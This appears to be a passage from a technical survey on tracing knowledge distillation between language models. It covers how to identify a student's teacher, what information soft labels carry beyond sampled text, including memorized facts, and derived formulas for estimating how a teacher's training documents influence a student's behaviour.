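Models related by distillation are hard to tell apart. Jang and colleagues tested seven students of DeepSeek-R1 with the original ten candidates, and SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 for all seven. When they added the other six students to each candidate list, SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 for only one, while the reference-based method still got six right. Text alone may identify a family of models without showing which member was the teacher, and the members can have very different training data.

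The relations between real candidate teachers are often unknown. Rawat and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen Team, when they used the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference. But when they tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. They call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another.

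If a student had several teachers, a method that names only one will miss the others. Dream-7B, whose instruction data included responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved toward both models' grammar. When a student is trained on one teacher after another, the later teacher can hide the earlier one. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students a second time on 800 responses from a new teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 runs after 40 of these responses, and in all 36 after 200. In another 18 runs, with 1,000 new responses, they removed the new teacher from the candidates to see whether the old one would rank first. By the end of training, it did so in 6 runs, the number expected by chance with three candidates.

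The first teacher may still affect the student's behavior even though its grammar no longer shows. Also, if two training histories are equally likely beforehand, no test of outputs can tell them apart with accuracy above (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any possible set of outputs. If both histories produce the same distribution of outputs, *d* is zero and the best possible accuracy is 50%.

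Formatting can falsely suggest a teacher or hide the real one. Llama 3.3 70B often starts its steps with a heading such as "## Step 1", but a developer could get the same heading from any model by asking for it. Jang and colleagues removed such markup and found that all 19 mathematics student models had still moved toward their teachers, so formatting does not explain the whole signal. An unusual prompt can also make a teacher write differently than it normally does. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B follow a specialized solution format, their method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's writing raised this to three.

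A model can have an unintended teacher. If its pretraining data includes many web pages written by Company B's assistant, it can pick up some of the assistant's style even though no one set out to distill it. A watermark match doesn't settle whether the distillation was deliberate, because it shows that marked text was in the training data but not how it got there. Even a small amount of marked text can produce a match. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detection with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the mark. The firm in the invented case should therefore also test the open model from before its algebra training, as it would when asking who built it.

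## What soft labels carry that sampled answers do not

An investigator who has identified the teacher still needs to know what kind of output it gave the student. The probabilities in a soft label depend on all of the teacher's parameters, so they can carry information about training data unrelated to the text being labeled.

### The distillation loss and its temperature

Most later work on soft labels builds on the method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. For each possible answer *i*, let the teacher's logit be *v* and the student's be *z*. Dividing the logits by a temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities gives

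$$q_i(T)=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad \pi_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

for the teacher and the student. The student then minimizes

$$L=-(1-\lambda)\log \pi_y(1)\;-\;\lambda\,T^2\sum_i q_i(T)\log \pi_i(T)$$

where *y* is the correct answer and λ is the weight on the soft label. The factor *T*² is there because the gradients from the soft label shrink roughly as 1/*T*², so the soft label would otherwise lose its effect as the temperature rose.

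Suppose a teacher classifies a handwritten 2 and has only three possible answers:

| | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Hard label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft label, *T* = 1 | 99.75% | 0.247% | 0.0045% |
| Soft label, *T* = 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |

A differently written 2 might have logits of 10, 0 and 4. Both images would have the hard label 2, which doesn't record that the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7.

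Raising the temperature makes small probabilities count more in training. It adds no information, because anyone with the exact probabilities at one temperature can calculate them at any other. Suppose the student's logits for the first image are 10, 2 and 2, so it treats 3 and 7 as equally unlikely. The gradient of the soft-label term with respect to each logit is *T*(π − *q*). For the digit 3, this is −0.002 at *T* = 1 and −0.33 at *T* = 5, so the push toward a higher logit is about 150 times stronger at *T* = 5.

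At very high temperatures, the student in effect copies the teacher's logits, apart from any constant added to all of them. Copying all the logits is not always best, since the very negative ones may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues used a student with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

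### A digit the student never saw

Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed a large group of models into one small model by training it to match their logits. Hinton and colleagues showed that this was a special case of distillation and argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers show how it generalizes. For example, a model has a tiny chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. Researchers call this information "dark knowledge".

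Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. Without any adjustment, the student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. Most of its errors came from a low bias for 3, the constant that a network adds to an answer's logit for every image. Raising that bias by 3.5 let the student classify 98.6% of the 3s correctly, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose 3.5 for working best on the test set.

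The student could learn the shape of a 3 because the soft labels on other digits showed how much each one resembled a 3. Another student trained only on 7s and 8s made 47.3% errors across all ten digits, and 13.2% after a similar correction to its biases. (A later digit experiment trains the student without any of the ten digit outputs.)

In both cases the teacher had trained on digits missing from the student's training images. An investigator who searched those images for how the student learned to recognize 3s would find no 3s.

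### Why soft labels help

Researchers disagree about why soft labels improve students, and the explanations have different implications for tracing.

On one account, dark knowledge teaches the student which answers resemble each other. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared the internal features of image classifiers and found that students shared 170 features with their teachers, while models of the same size trained without a teacher shared 96. But when the correct class was left out, the teacher's average soft label for each class correlated at about 0.85 with the mistakes of models trained without that teacher. Much of the similarity structure therefore comes from the images themselves, so a student that confuses beavers with otters need not have learned to do so from a particular teacher.

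Soft labels may simply act as regularization, discouraging overconfidence. Label smoothing does this without a teacher, by moving some probability from the correct answer evenly to the others. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018) tested the idea by scrambling the teacher's probabilities among all answers except its top choice. In one case, the teacher had an error rate of 18.25%, and a student with the same architecture reached 16.95% with the full soft labels and 17.84% with scrambled ones. Across four network sizes, scrambling preserved 26% to 61% of the improvement, so knowing which wrong answers are similar accounts for only part of the benefit.

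Soft labels can also give better probability estimates than hard labels. If an image is a 3 with probability 0.7, its hard label is a noisy sample. For a student that already gives the right probability, the gradient on the logit for 3 would be −0.3 when the label is 3 and +0.7 when it isn't. These gradients average to zero, but each one still moves the student away from the right probability. A soft label of 0.7 gives a gradient of zero every time. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that, on this view, a good teacher has accurate probabilities and need not have the most correct answers.

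*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a version of this result for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. In this setting, soft and hard labels lead the student to the same solution, but soft labels do so with less noise. The advantage disappears when the correct labels are nearly certain. Noise reduction alone would leave nothing in the finished student that is peculiar to its teacher. But the proof assumes that the teacher is the best possible model of its kind for the data, and real teachers have their own errors.

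Lu and Liu (2026) found in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that a teacher can help a student without being more capable than it. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on both the real next tokens and the soft labels of a teacher with the same size and amount of training. The model's average score on 15 benchmarks was 1.5% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary pretraining. Regularization and better probability estimates could each explain this gain.

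### Separating the explanations

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, compared the explanations by varying how much data the student received. The teacher always trained on the full dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy of students trained on hard labels and the change from each alternative:

| Share of the data given to the student | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Teacher's soft labels |
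|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 points | +25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 points | +8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 points | +2.1 points |

Label smoothing cannot explain a gain of 25 points. Replacing the teacher's soft labels with its hard labels also reduced the gain, especially for students with little data. This reduction could come from losing either class similarities or better probability estimates, since both should help most when data is scarce. For images, distilled students' internal features were closer to the teacher's, which supports the class-similarity explanation. For language models, distilled students' features were often less similar to the teacher's than those of models trained without a teacher.

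For tracing, it matters more that the student with 10% of the images had a teacher trained on the other 90%. Some of the gain probably reflects what the teacher learned from images the student never received.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained teachers and students on the same data. They also trained control students on uniform targets, which contain no information from a teacher. In one image experiment, the best students with uniform targets reached 65.7% accuracy, the best distilled students 64.4%, and students trained on hard labels alone 64.0%. But only the teacher's soft labels made students more like the teacher. Distilled students disagreed with it on as few as 13.6% of test images, while every control group disagreed on at least 19.5%.

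Distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, much more than on images it got right. Shared mistakes are therefore better evidence of transfer than higher accuracy, which a student can also gain from targets that don't come from a teacher.

Students often fail to match their teacher even when they share its architecture. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), students gave the teacher's top answer on only 79% of their own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The students had enough capacity, since the teacher's final parameters would have given a perfect match, but ordinary training did not find those parameters unless the student started close to them.

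Giving teacher and student the same random starting parameters did not improve their agreement on test images, which was about 77% either way. Transfer is stronger between language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base, which start with most of their abilities already in place. Stanton and colleagues also found that students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. To use agreement as evidence, an investigator therefore needs a control student taught by another model.

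### Recovering labels that the student never received

In the digit experiment, the teacher had general knowledge about the shape of 3s. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether soft labels also carry facts that a teacher has merely memorized. They trained teachers on random labels, then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the same examples and tested them on the rest. Because random labels have no pattern to learn, a student can beat chance on the held-out examples only through information from the teacher.

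In the simplest case, the examples were points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. The teacher learned the labels of all the points, and the students trained on 60% of them. On the remaining points, students trained on hard labels scored about 30%, close to chance, while those trained on soft labels scored about 50%. With 20 labels, the hard-label students scored about 6% and the soft-label students about 66%.

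The effect also appeared when the data had a pattern but the teacher had not learned it. Behrens and Zdeborová used addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained small transformers as teachers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such networks first memorize their training pairs and only much later learn the rule. They stopped training one teacher while it was mostly memorizing, another slightly later, and a third after it had learned to add.

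A student can be tested under this design on pairs that only the teacher trained on and on pairs that neither model trained on. A student that had learned to add would do well on both. With soft labels at a temperature of 10, students of the memorizing teachers did better on the pairs that only the teacher had trained on, and reached 100% on them when they received enough of the teacher's other pairs. On pairs that neither model had trained on, they did no better than the teacher despite training five times as long, so they had acquired the teacher's memorized answers without learning to add.

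Temperature strongly affected this result. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost identical to hard labels, and the choice of teacher no longer affected the students. Given enough data, these students learned to add even when their teacher could not. The higher temperature transferred more of the teacher's function, including what it had memorized and its failure to learn the rule.

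### How one label can reveal another

Logistic regression shows how this works. Suppose a model has two weights and multiplies each by one of an example's two coordinates. The sum is the logit, and the label is positive or negative according to its sign. The teacher trains on three examples:

- A, at (1, 0), has a positive label.
- B, at (0, 1), has a negative label.
- C, at (1, 3), has a random label.

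If C is negative, the teacher might learn the weights 2 and −1, which give C a logit of 2 − 3 = −1. If C is positive, the teacher might learn 4 and −1, which give C a logit of 4 − 3 = 1.

A student given only A and B gets the same hard labels whether C is positive or negative, so those labels contain no information about C. But the teacher's probability that A is positive is 88% if C is negative and 98% if C is positive. The student can calculate both weights from the exact soft labels on A and B, and then C's label from the weights. The soft label on A carries information about C because fitting C changed a weight that the teacher also uses for A.

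With *d* weights, each exact logit supplies one linear equation. If the teacher trained on *n* examples and the student receives a fraction ρ of them, the student has ρ*n* equations. For random inputs like those in the experiment, it can identify the teacher's weights exactly when

$$\rho n \ge d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n}{d}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}$$

The teacher can memorize random labels only up to about *n*/*d* = 2. Beyond that point, a student could still copy the teacher, but the teacher would get some labels wrong. When ρ is 0.8, complete recovery should therefore be possible for *n*/*d* between 1.25 and 2. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with 1,600 weights, students scored at least 99% on the held-out fifth of the examples once *n*/*d* reached about 1.26. Below the threshold, students still scored above the 50% expected by chance.

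Among networks with a hidden layer, some students memorized their soft labels and did somewhat better than chance on the held-out examples. With enough data, others jumped to 100% accuracy on both the training and held-out examples during training, as they came to match the whole teacher. Just before this jump, their accuracy was close to that of control students trained on soft labels swapped between examples of the same class. The swap preserved each example's correct class but broke the link between the example and the rest of its soft label.

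Behrens and Zdeborová also fine-tuned GPT-2 to assign one of 1,000 random classes to each of 6,000 sequences of three numbers. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences scored 21%, 52% and 65% on the rest, compared with 0.1% by chance. These experiments used artificial datasets and mostly small models, and the temperature for GPT-2 was high, at 20. They show that soft labels can carry memorized facts, but not how often this happens when a teacher trains on ordinary text.

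### What a search for similar content can miss

People often look for the cause of a behavior by searching the student's data for examples that resemble it. With soft labels, the examples that caused the behavior may not resemble it. For example, if a student of the memorizing teacher gives 17 as the answer to 60 + 70 modulo 113, it may have learned this from soft labels on other sums, and the pair 60 and 70 may appear only in the teacher's training data.

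Filtering by content has the same weakness. In another experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every example of one class from the student's data but left that class in the soft labels of other examples. The student still did well on the missing class. When they instead kept the class's examples but removed the class from all other examples' soft labels, accuracy on it fell sharply, so those soft labels contributed more than the class's own examples.

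Suppose the firm in the invented case had received Company B's full probabilities along with the algebra solutions. The soft label at every position would have included a probability for each token in Company B's name, but a text search would still find no mention of the company. To check whether the soft labels matter, the firm could train another student on the same solutions with hard labels only. If the new student no longer answers "Company B", the soft labels probably transmitted the behavior. If it still does, the cause could be the text or the student's base model.

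The teacher's scores in on-policy distillation could carry the same kind of information, even when the student receives only one number per token. In the logistic regression case, one exact number per example was enough to recover the teacher.

### Many samples and truncated logits

Sampled text can recover some of what a single hard label discards. If the teacher's answer *a* is a random draw from its probabilities *q*, the average hard-label loss is exactly the soft-label loss at a temperature of 1:

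$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[-\log \pi(a)\right]=-\sum_a q(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Soft labels and sampled answers would give the student the same training signal if the number of samples were unlimited. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, averaging *k* teacher responses to each input makes the noise in the student's targets, and the variation between students, shrink in proportion to 1/*k*.

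Estimating the probability of a rare answer from samples takes many draws. In the handwritten 2 example, a 3 would appear about once in 400 draws and a 7 about once in 22,000. Estimating these probabilities to within about 10% would take roughly 40,000 draws for the 3 and 2.2 million for the 7. If the developer always takes the teacher's most likely answer, further draws add no information.

This is harder with long text, because two sampled solutions soon diverge and most later contexts occur only once. A student can still combine evidence from many similar contexts. This may be why a slight but consistent shift in a teacher's choices can reach the student through a large set of sampled text, as the animal preferences did through number sequences.

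Storing only the *k* largest probabilities creates a different problem, because the student never sees the others, however much data it receives. In the handwritten 2 example at *T* = 5, keeping the top two answers and rescaling them would give 77% for 2, 23% for 3 and nothing for 7. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this truncation gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and reports that it harms performance and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The paper's alternative is to store a random sample of tokens, weighted so that the average training signal equals that of the full distribution.

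Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that top-*k* labels may also fail to pass on memorized information. When they set the smallest of 100 soft-label entries to zero, losing even one entry seriously reduced recovery in cases where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher. Some of the damage may come from the false zero, though, since the student trains toward a probability the teacher never gave. An investigator should therefore record both the cutoff and how the missing entries were handled.

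## Estimating the influence of teacher training data on the student

The records of a distillation run can show what text and probabilities the student received, but not which of the teacher's training documents shaped them. Retraining both models for every candidate document is impractical, so researchers have to estimate how a small change in one document's weight in the teacher's training would affect the teacher, the data it generates, and then the student's behavior.

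No published method appears to estimate how a teacher's training data influences a separate student. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which studies how to pay musicians whose recordings train AI models, describes a similar chain, from original music through a model and its synthetic music to later uses. It warns that noise compounds at each stage but does not calculate the influence. We derived the formulas for chained influence below from standard results ourselves, and we know of no test of them on a real teacher and student.

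### Scores that stop at the student's training data

Several papers use the term "distillation influence" for something narrower. Ren, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation*, score each training example by multiplying two gradients of the student:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{distill}}(x_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

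Ren and colleagues compare the gradient of the student's loss in matching the teacher on example *i* with the gradient of the student's loss on a held-out validation batch. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example lowers both losses. Their method gives such examples more weight while training the teacher and student together. On six text classification tasks, their students did better than those trained with ten other distillation methods.

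This score treats the teacher's output as a fixed target. If both models trained on the same algebra problem, removing it would also have slightly changed the teacher's probabilities on other problems, and the score omits this effect. *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds the inverse Hessian but also holds the teacher's parameters fixed. *Distill on a Diet* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does compute influence scores on the teacher, but uses them to choose a smaller training set for the student, not to explain the student's behavior. *Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (2025) uses a "distillation influence function" to measure how a real example affects the condensing of a dataset into a small synthetic one, with no teacher model involved.

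At most, these methods estimate how the generated data influences the student. To estimate chained influence, we also need to know how the teacher's training data influences what the teacher generates.

### The formula for soft labels

Let φ be the teacher's parameters and θ the student's. As before, *q* is the teacher's probability for a token and π is the student's. Giving the teacher's training document *z* a little extra weight ε moves the teacher by the ordinary influence formula:

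$$\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H_T^{-1}g_z$$

where *g* is the gradient of the teacher's loss on *z*, and the subscript *T* marks the teacher's Hessian (*S* will mark the student's). The student then minimizes the soft-label loss, averaged over contexts *c*:

$$D(\theta,\varphi)=-\mathbb{E}_c\sum_a q_\varphi(a\mid c)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)$$

At the minimum, the slope of *D* with respect to θ is zero. If the teacher moves by *d*φ, the slope changes, and the student has to move until it is zero again:

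$$H_S\,d\theta^*+C\,d\varphi=0,\qquad C=\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial\theta\,\partial\varphi^{\top}}$$

The matrix *C* is the mixed second derivative of the distillation loss. It records how the student's gradient changes when the teacher's parameters change. It has a row for each student parameter and a column for each teacher parameter, so the models can differ in size. Solving for the student's movement and substituting the teacher's gives

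$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H_S^{-1}C\left(-H_T^{-1}g_z\right)=H_S^{-1}C\,H_T^{-1}g_z$$

and the effect on a behavior *f* is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H_S^{-1}\,C\,H_T^{-1}\,g_z$$

The two minus signs have canceled, but *C* contains another. Only *q* in the loss depends on φ, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Therefore

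$$C=-\,\mathbb{E}_{c,\;a\sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)\;\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(a\mid c)^{\top}\right]$$

with the answers *a* drawn from the teacher.

We can check this with a simple case. Suppose each model's only parameter is its logit for "yes" on a single yes-or-no question, and both give "yes" a probability of 0.8. Then *H* for the student is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and *C* is −0.16, so the student's logit moves one for one with the teacher's, as it should.

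Putting *C* into the formula splits the influence into two factors for each possible answer:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\;a\sim q}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^{\top}H_S^{-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)}_{\text{effect of answer } a \text{ on the student}}\;\times\;\underbrace{-\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(a\mid c)^{\top}H_T^{-1}g_z}_{\text{effect of } z \text{ on the teacher's log-probability}}\Big]$$

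A document influences the student by this route only if it changes the teacher's probabilities on the distillation text. The average includes answers that do not appear in the text, such as Company B's name.

The formula has to match the labels the student received. If the loss gives soft labels a weight λ at temperature *T*, *C* is multiplied by λ*T*² and uses both models' probabilities at that temperature. If the developer kept only the largest probabilities and rescaled them, *q* is the rescaled distribution. For on-policy distillation that minimizes the reverse divergence, from student to teacher, *C* has the same form but uses answers drawn from the student. This version treats the student's text as fixed, so it leaves out how changes to the student would change the text the teacher scores.

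### What the derivation assumes about training

Like the single-model formula, this one assumes that training reached a minimum. If it didn't, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem in tracing a fine-tuned model's predictions to its pretraining data. It finds *H*⁻¹*b* without inverting *H* by minimizing an expression built on *H*², which has no negative eigenvalues, and adds a small damping term where the calculation is unstable. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and applies the method to dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned language model.

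Influence functions also have some theoretical support without convexity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how data changes the distribution of outcomes over training runs, and show that in this setting influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through the whole training process. This favors reading a chained estimate as an average over possible students rather than as an account of one released model.

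Starting weights are a harder problem. If the student's loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, so sharing a base model with the teacher would make no difference. In the number-sequence experiments of Tang and colleagues it made a large difference. Chen and colleagues and Bao and colleagues handle the same problem in fine-tuning by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights θ₀:

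$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The penalty adds α to every diagonal entry of the student's Hessian, which keeps the estimated parameter movement small in directions that the distillation data barely constrains. The student wasn't actually trained with this penalty, so α is a modeling choice, and an investigator should check whether other values change the ranking of documents.

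The penalty also gives a formula for a document in the pretraining data of the student's own base. Such a document moves θ₀, and the student follows:

$$-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,(H_S+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_B^{-1}\,g_z^{B}$$

where *B* marks the base model's Hessian and gradient. Chen and colleagues derived this kind of term for pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Adding it to the chained influence covers both routes, but a sum has no place for an interaction between them. In the invented two-by-two table, removing the teacher's copy of the dialogues lowers the rate by 32 points and removing the base's copy lowers it by 30. Even perfect estimates of those two effects would predict a fall of 62 points when both copies go, and the true fall is 35.

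### The formula for sampled text

Sampled text needs a different derivation because a token either changes or stays the same, so the text has no derivative with respect to φ. The probability of producing the text does. Let *G* be a generated dataset with answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ to prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *F*(*G*) be the behavior of a student trained on it. The average over all datasets that the teacher might write is

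$$J(\varphi)=\sum_G q_\varphi(G)\,F(G)$$

Using the same rule for the derivative of a probability gives the score-function identity, which also underlies policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\varphi J=\mathbb{E}_G\left[F(G)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(y_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

*Learning To Simulate* (2018) used an early version of this approach to tune a simulator that makes training data. It trained a model on each generated dataset. The reward for the simulator's settings was the model's accuracy minus a running average of earlier accuracies. This gives one number per training run, which is not enough to identify which of 50,000 algebra solutions mattered.

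We can get a separate number for each example without changing the average. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇log *q* over the teacher's own answers to a prompt is zero. We can therefore subtract from *F*(*G*) any quantity that does not depend on *y*ᵢ. A useful choice is *F*(*G*₋ᵢ), the behavior of a student trained without example *i*:

$$\nabla_\varphi J=\mathbb{E}_G\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(G)-F(G_{-i})\big)\,\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(y_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

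This is still exact if the teacher samples its answers independently. The difference in parentheses is the effect of one generated example on the student, and an influence function can estimate it. Multiplying by the teacher's movement, −*H*⁻¹*g*, gives the chained influence to first order:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,t_i(z)$$

$$s_i=\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta f^{\top}H_S^{-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad t_i(z)=-\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(y_i\mid x_i)^{\top}H_T^{-1}g_z$$

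Here *s*ᵢ is the effect of generated example *i* on the student's behavior, and *t*ᵢ(*z*) is the effect of *z* on the teacher's log-probability of that example. The existing generated dataset serves as a single sample for an average over datasets, so the sum estimates what would happen if the teacher generated new data.

The formula requires the probabilities the teacher sampled from, after any temperature or truncation. It does not apply if the developer always took the most likely token, because a small change in the teacher then usually leaves the output the same and occasionally switches a whole answer.

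Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, come closest to a working version of this method. They train a generator to write text that will have a chosen effect on a second model. To do this, they train the second model on the generated text, differentiate through that training to find each text's influence, and use the influence as the generator's reward. In one experiment, a Llama 3.2 generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a QR code in a 21-by-21 patch of its output weights. The product of example effects and log-probability gradients can evidently steer a second model precisely. However, Thrush and colleagues change the generator's parameters directly and do not examine which of its training documents would have changed them.

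Their proof also shows when the approximation is good. For a student trained by plain stochastic gradient descent for *K* steps, with learning rate η and batch size *B*, the error in the generator's gradient is of order

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta K}$$

Larger batches shrink only the first term. The second term is small only if the learning rate times the number of steps is small, which is more likely in a short fine-tuning run than in a long one.

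Large changes in the teacher cause a separate error. Removing documents multiplies the probability of an answer by e^Δ, where Δ is the change in its log-probability, but the formula approximates this factor as 1 + Δ. For Δ = −0.2, the two values are 0.82 and 0.80. For a 1,000-token solution that loses 0.003 per token, Δ is −3, and the formula would replace a factor of 0.05 with the impossible value of −2. The sum also contains only answers that the original teacher wrote, so we can learn little from it about a retrained teacher that writes quite different answers.

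### Three generated examples

Suppose the generated data has three examples. The table gives invented effects for two documents in the teacher's training data, with each effect measured as the change from including the example or document:

| Generated example | Effect on the student's behavior | Effect of document *z* on the teacher's log-probability | Product for *z* | Effect of document *w* on the teacher's log-probability | Product for *w* |
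|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.040 | −0.60 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.005 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Sum | | | **0.015** | | **0.090** |

Example 1 has the largest effect on the student. An investigator who looked only at that example would credit *z* with 0.060, four times its total, and would rank it well above *w*. But *w* has a much higher total than *z*, mainly because *w* makes the teacher less likely to write example 2, and example 2 weakens the behavior. Searching for the teacher documents behind the most influential generated example therefore doesn't measure each document's total influence on the student.

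Summing over all the solutions, rather than reading only the top ones, matters more when the effect is spread thinly. Suppose 50,000 algebra solutions each contribute 0.00002 on average to a document's influence, with a standard deviation of 0.001. No single solution stands out, because the average is a fiftieth of the standard deviation, so reading the top 100 would mostly turn up noise. But the contributions sum to 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.22 if they vary independently.

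A simple precaution is to split the generated data into random halves and rank the teacher's documents with each. If the rankings disagree, the data cannot support a claim about individual documents. If they agree, sampling noise is small, but the estimate could still be wrong, because errors in the curvature estimate affect many examples in the same way and don't average out. Testing whether the estimate is right requires retraining.

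An investigator can also add up the influence scores of documents from the same source. Bouadi and colleagues traced a model's behavior to synthetic training tasks made by a program that recorded its settings for each task. Influence totals for each setting were slightly more consistent between training runs than scores for individual tasks. The program had no training data of its own, so the experiment did not involve a teacher.

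### Reducing noise with a baseline

Generated examples often have effects in common. Any algebra solution might make the student more fluent in English, for instance, and so slightly more likely to complete a sentence about Company B. Suppose this added 1 to all three student effects in the table. The total for *z* would become

$$1.30\times0.20+0.90\times0.40+1.05\times(-0.10)=0.515$$

The extra 0.5 is the added constant times the sum of the teacher effects, 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.10. It would average to zero over many datasets, because the teacher effects do, but in a single dataset it is much larger than the 0.015.

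The remedy is to sample several answers to each prompt and subtract a baseline, such as the average student effect of the other answers to that prompt. If the three examples answered the same prompt, the baselines would be −0.025, 0.175 and 0.10, and the total for *z* would be

$$0.325\times0.20-0.275\times0.40-0.05\times(-0.10)=-0.040$$

with or without the added constant. This has the opposite sign from 0.015, although both calculations estimate the same average. Three examples are simply too few to determine even the sign.

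Many reinforcement learning systems subtract the average of the whole group, including the answer itself. With *m* answers per prompt, this multiplies the result by (*m* − 1)/*m* on average, which doesn't change the ranking of documents if every prompt has the same number of answers.

For long answers, an investigator can reduce noise further by multiplying each token's log-probability by the effects on the student of only that token and later ones. This works because the choice of a token can affect the student only through that token and what the teacher writes after it.

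### Correcting for a filter

A filter changes the distribution of text that reaches the student. Suppose the developer keeps sampling until an answer passes, so that every prompt ends up with the same number of accepted answers. If *A*(*x*) is the probability that an answer to prompt *x* passes, the student receives an accepted answer *y* with probability *q*(*y* | *x*)/*A*(*x*). The gradient of its logarithm is

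$$\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(y\mid x)-\nabla_\varphi\log A(x)=\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\,\text{accepted}}\left[\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(y'\mid x)\right]$$

The influence formula should subtract from each teacher effect the average effect among accepted answers to the same prompt. Suppose a teacher writes correct solutions A and B with probability 10% each, and wrong solutions otherwise. If a training document doubles both probabilities to 20%, the log-probability of each correct solution rises by 0.69, and the uncorrected formula would give a nonzero influence. But the accepted solutions are still half A and half B, so the document has no effect on the student.

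With several accepted answers per prompt, subtracting the group's average student effect makes this correction automatically, because

$$\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)\,t_i=\sum_i s_i\,(t_i-\bar t)$$

With only one accepted answer, the investigator must sample more answers from the teacher, run them through the filter, and estimate the average from those that pass.

The correction is different if the developer draws one answer per prompt and drops the prompt when the answer fails. A teacher that is better at algebra then gives the student more data, and the estimate should include that effect. The original formula applies, with a student effect of zero for each rejected answer. Any baseline must be subtracted from these zeros too, so the developer needs to have kept the rejected answers.

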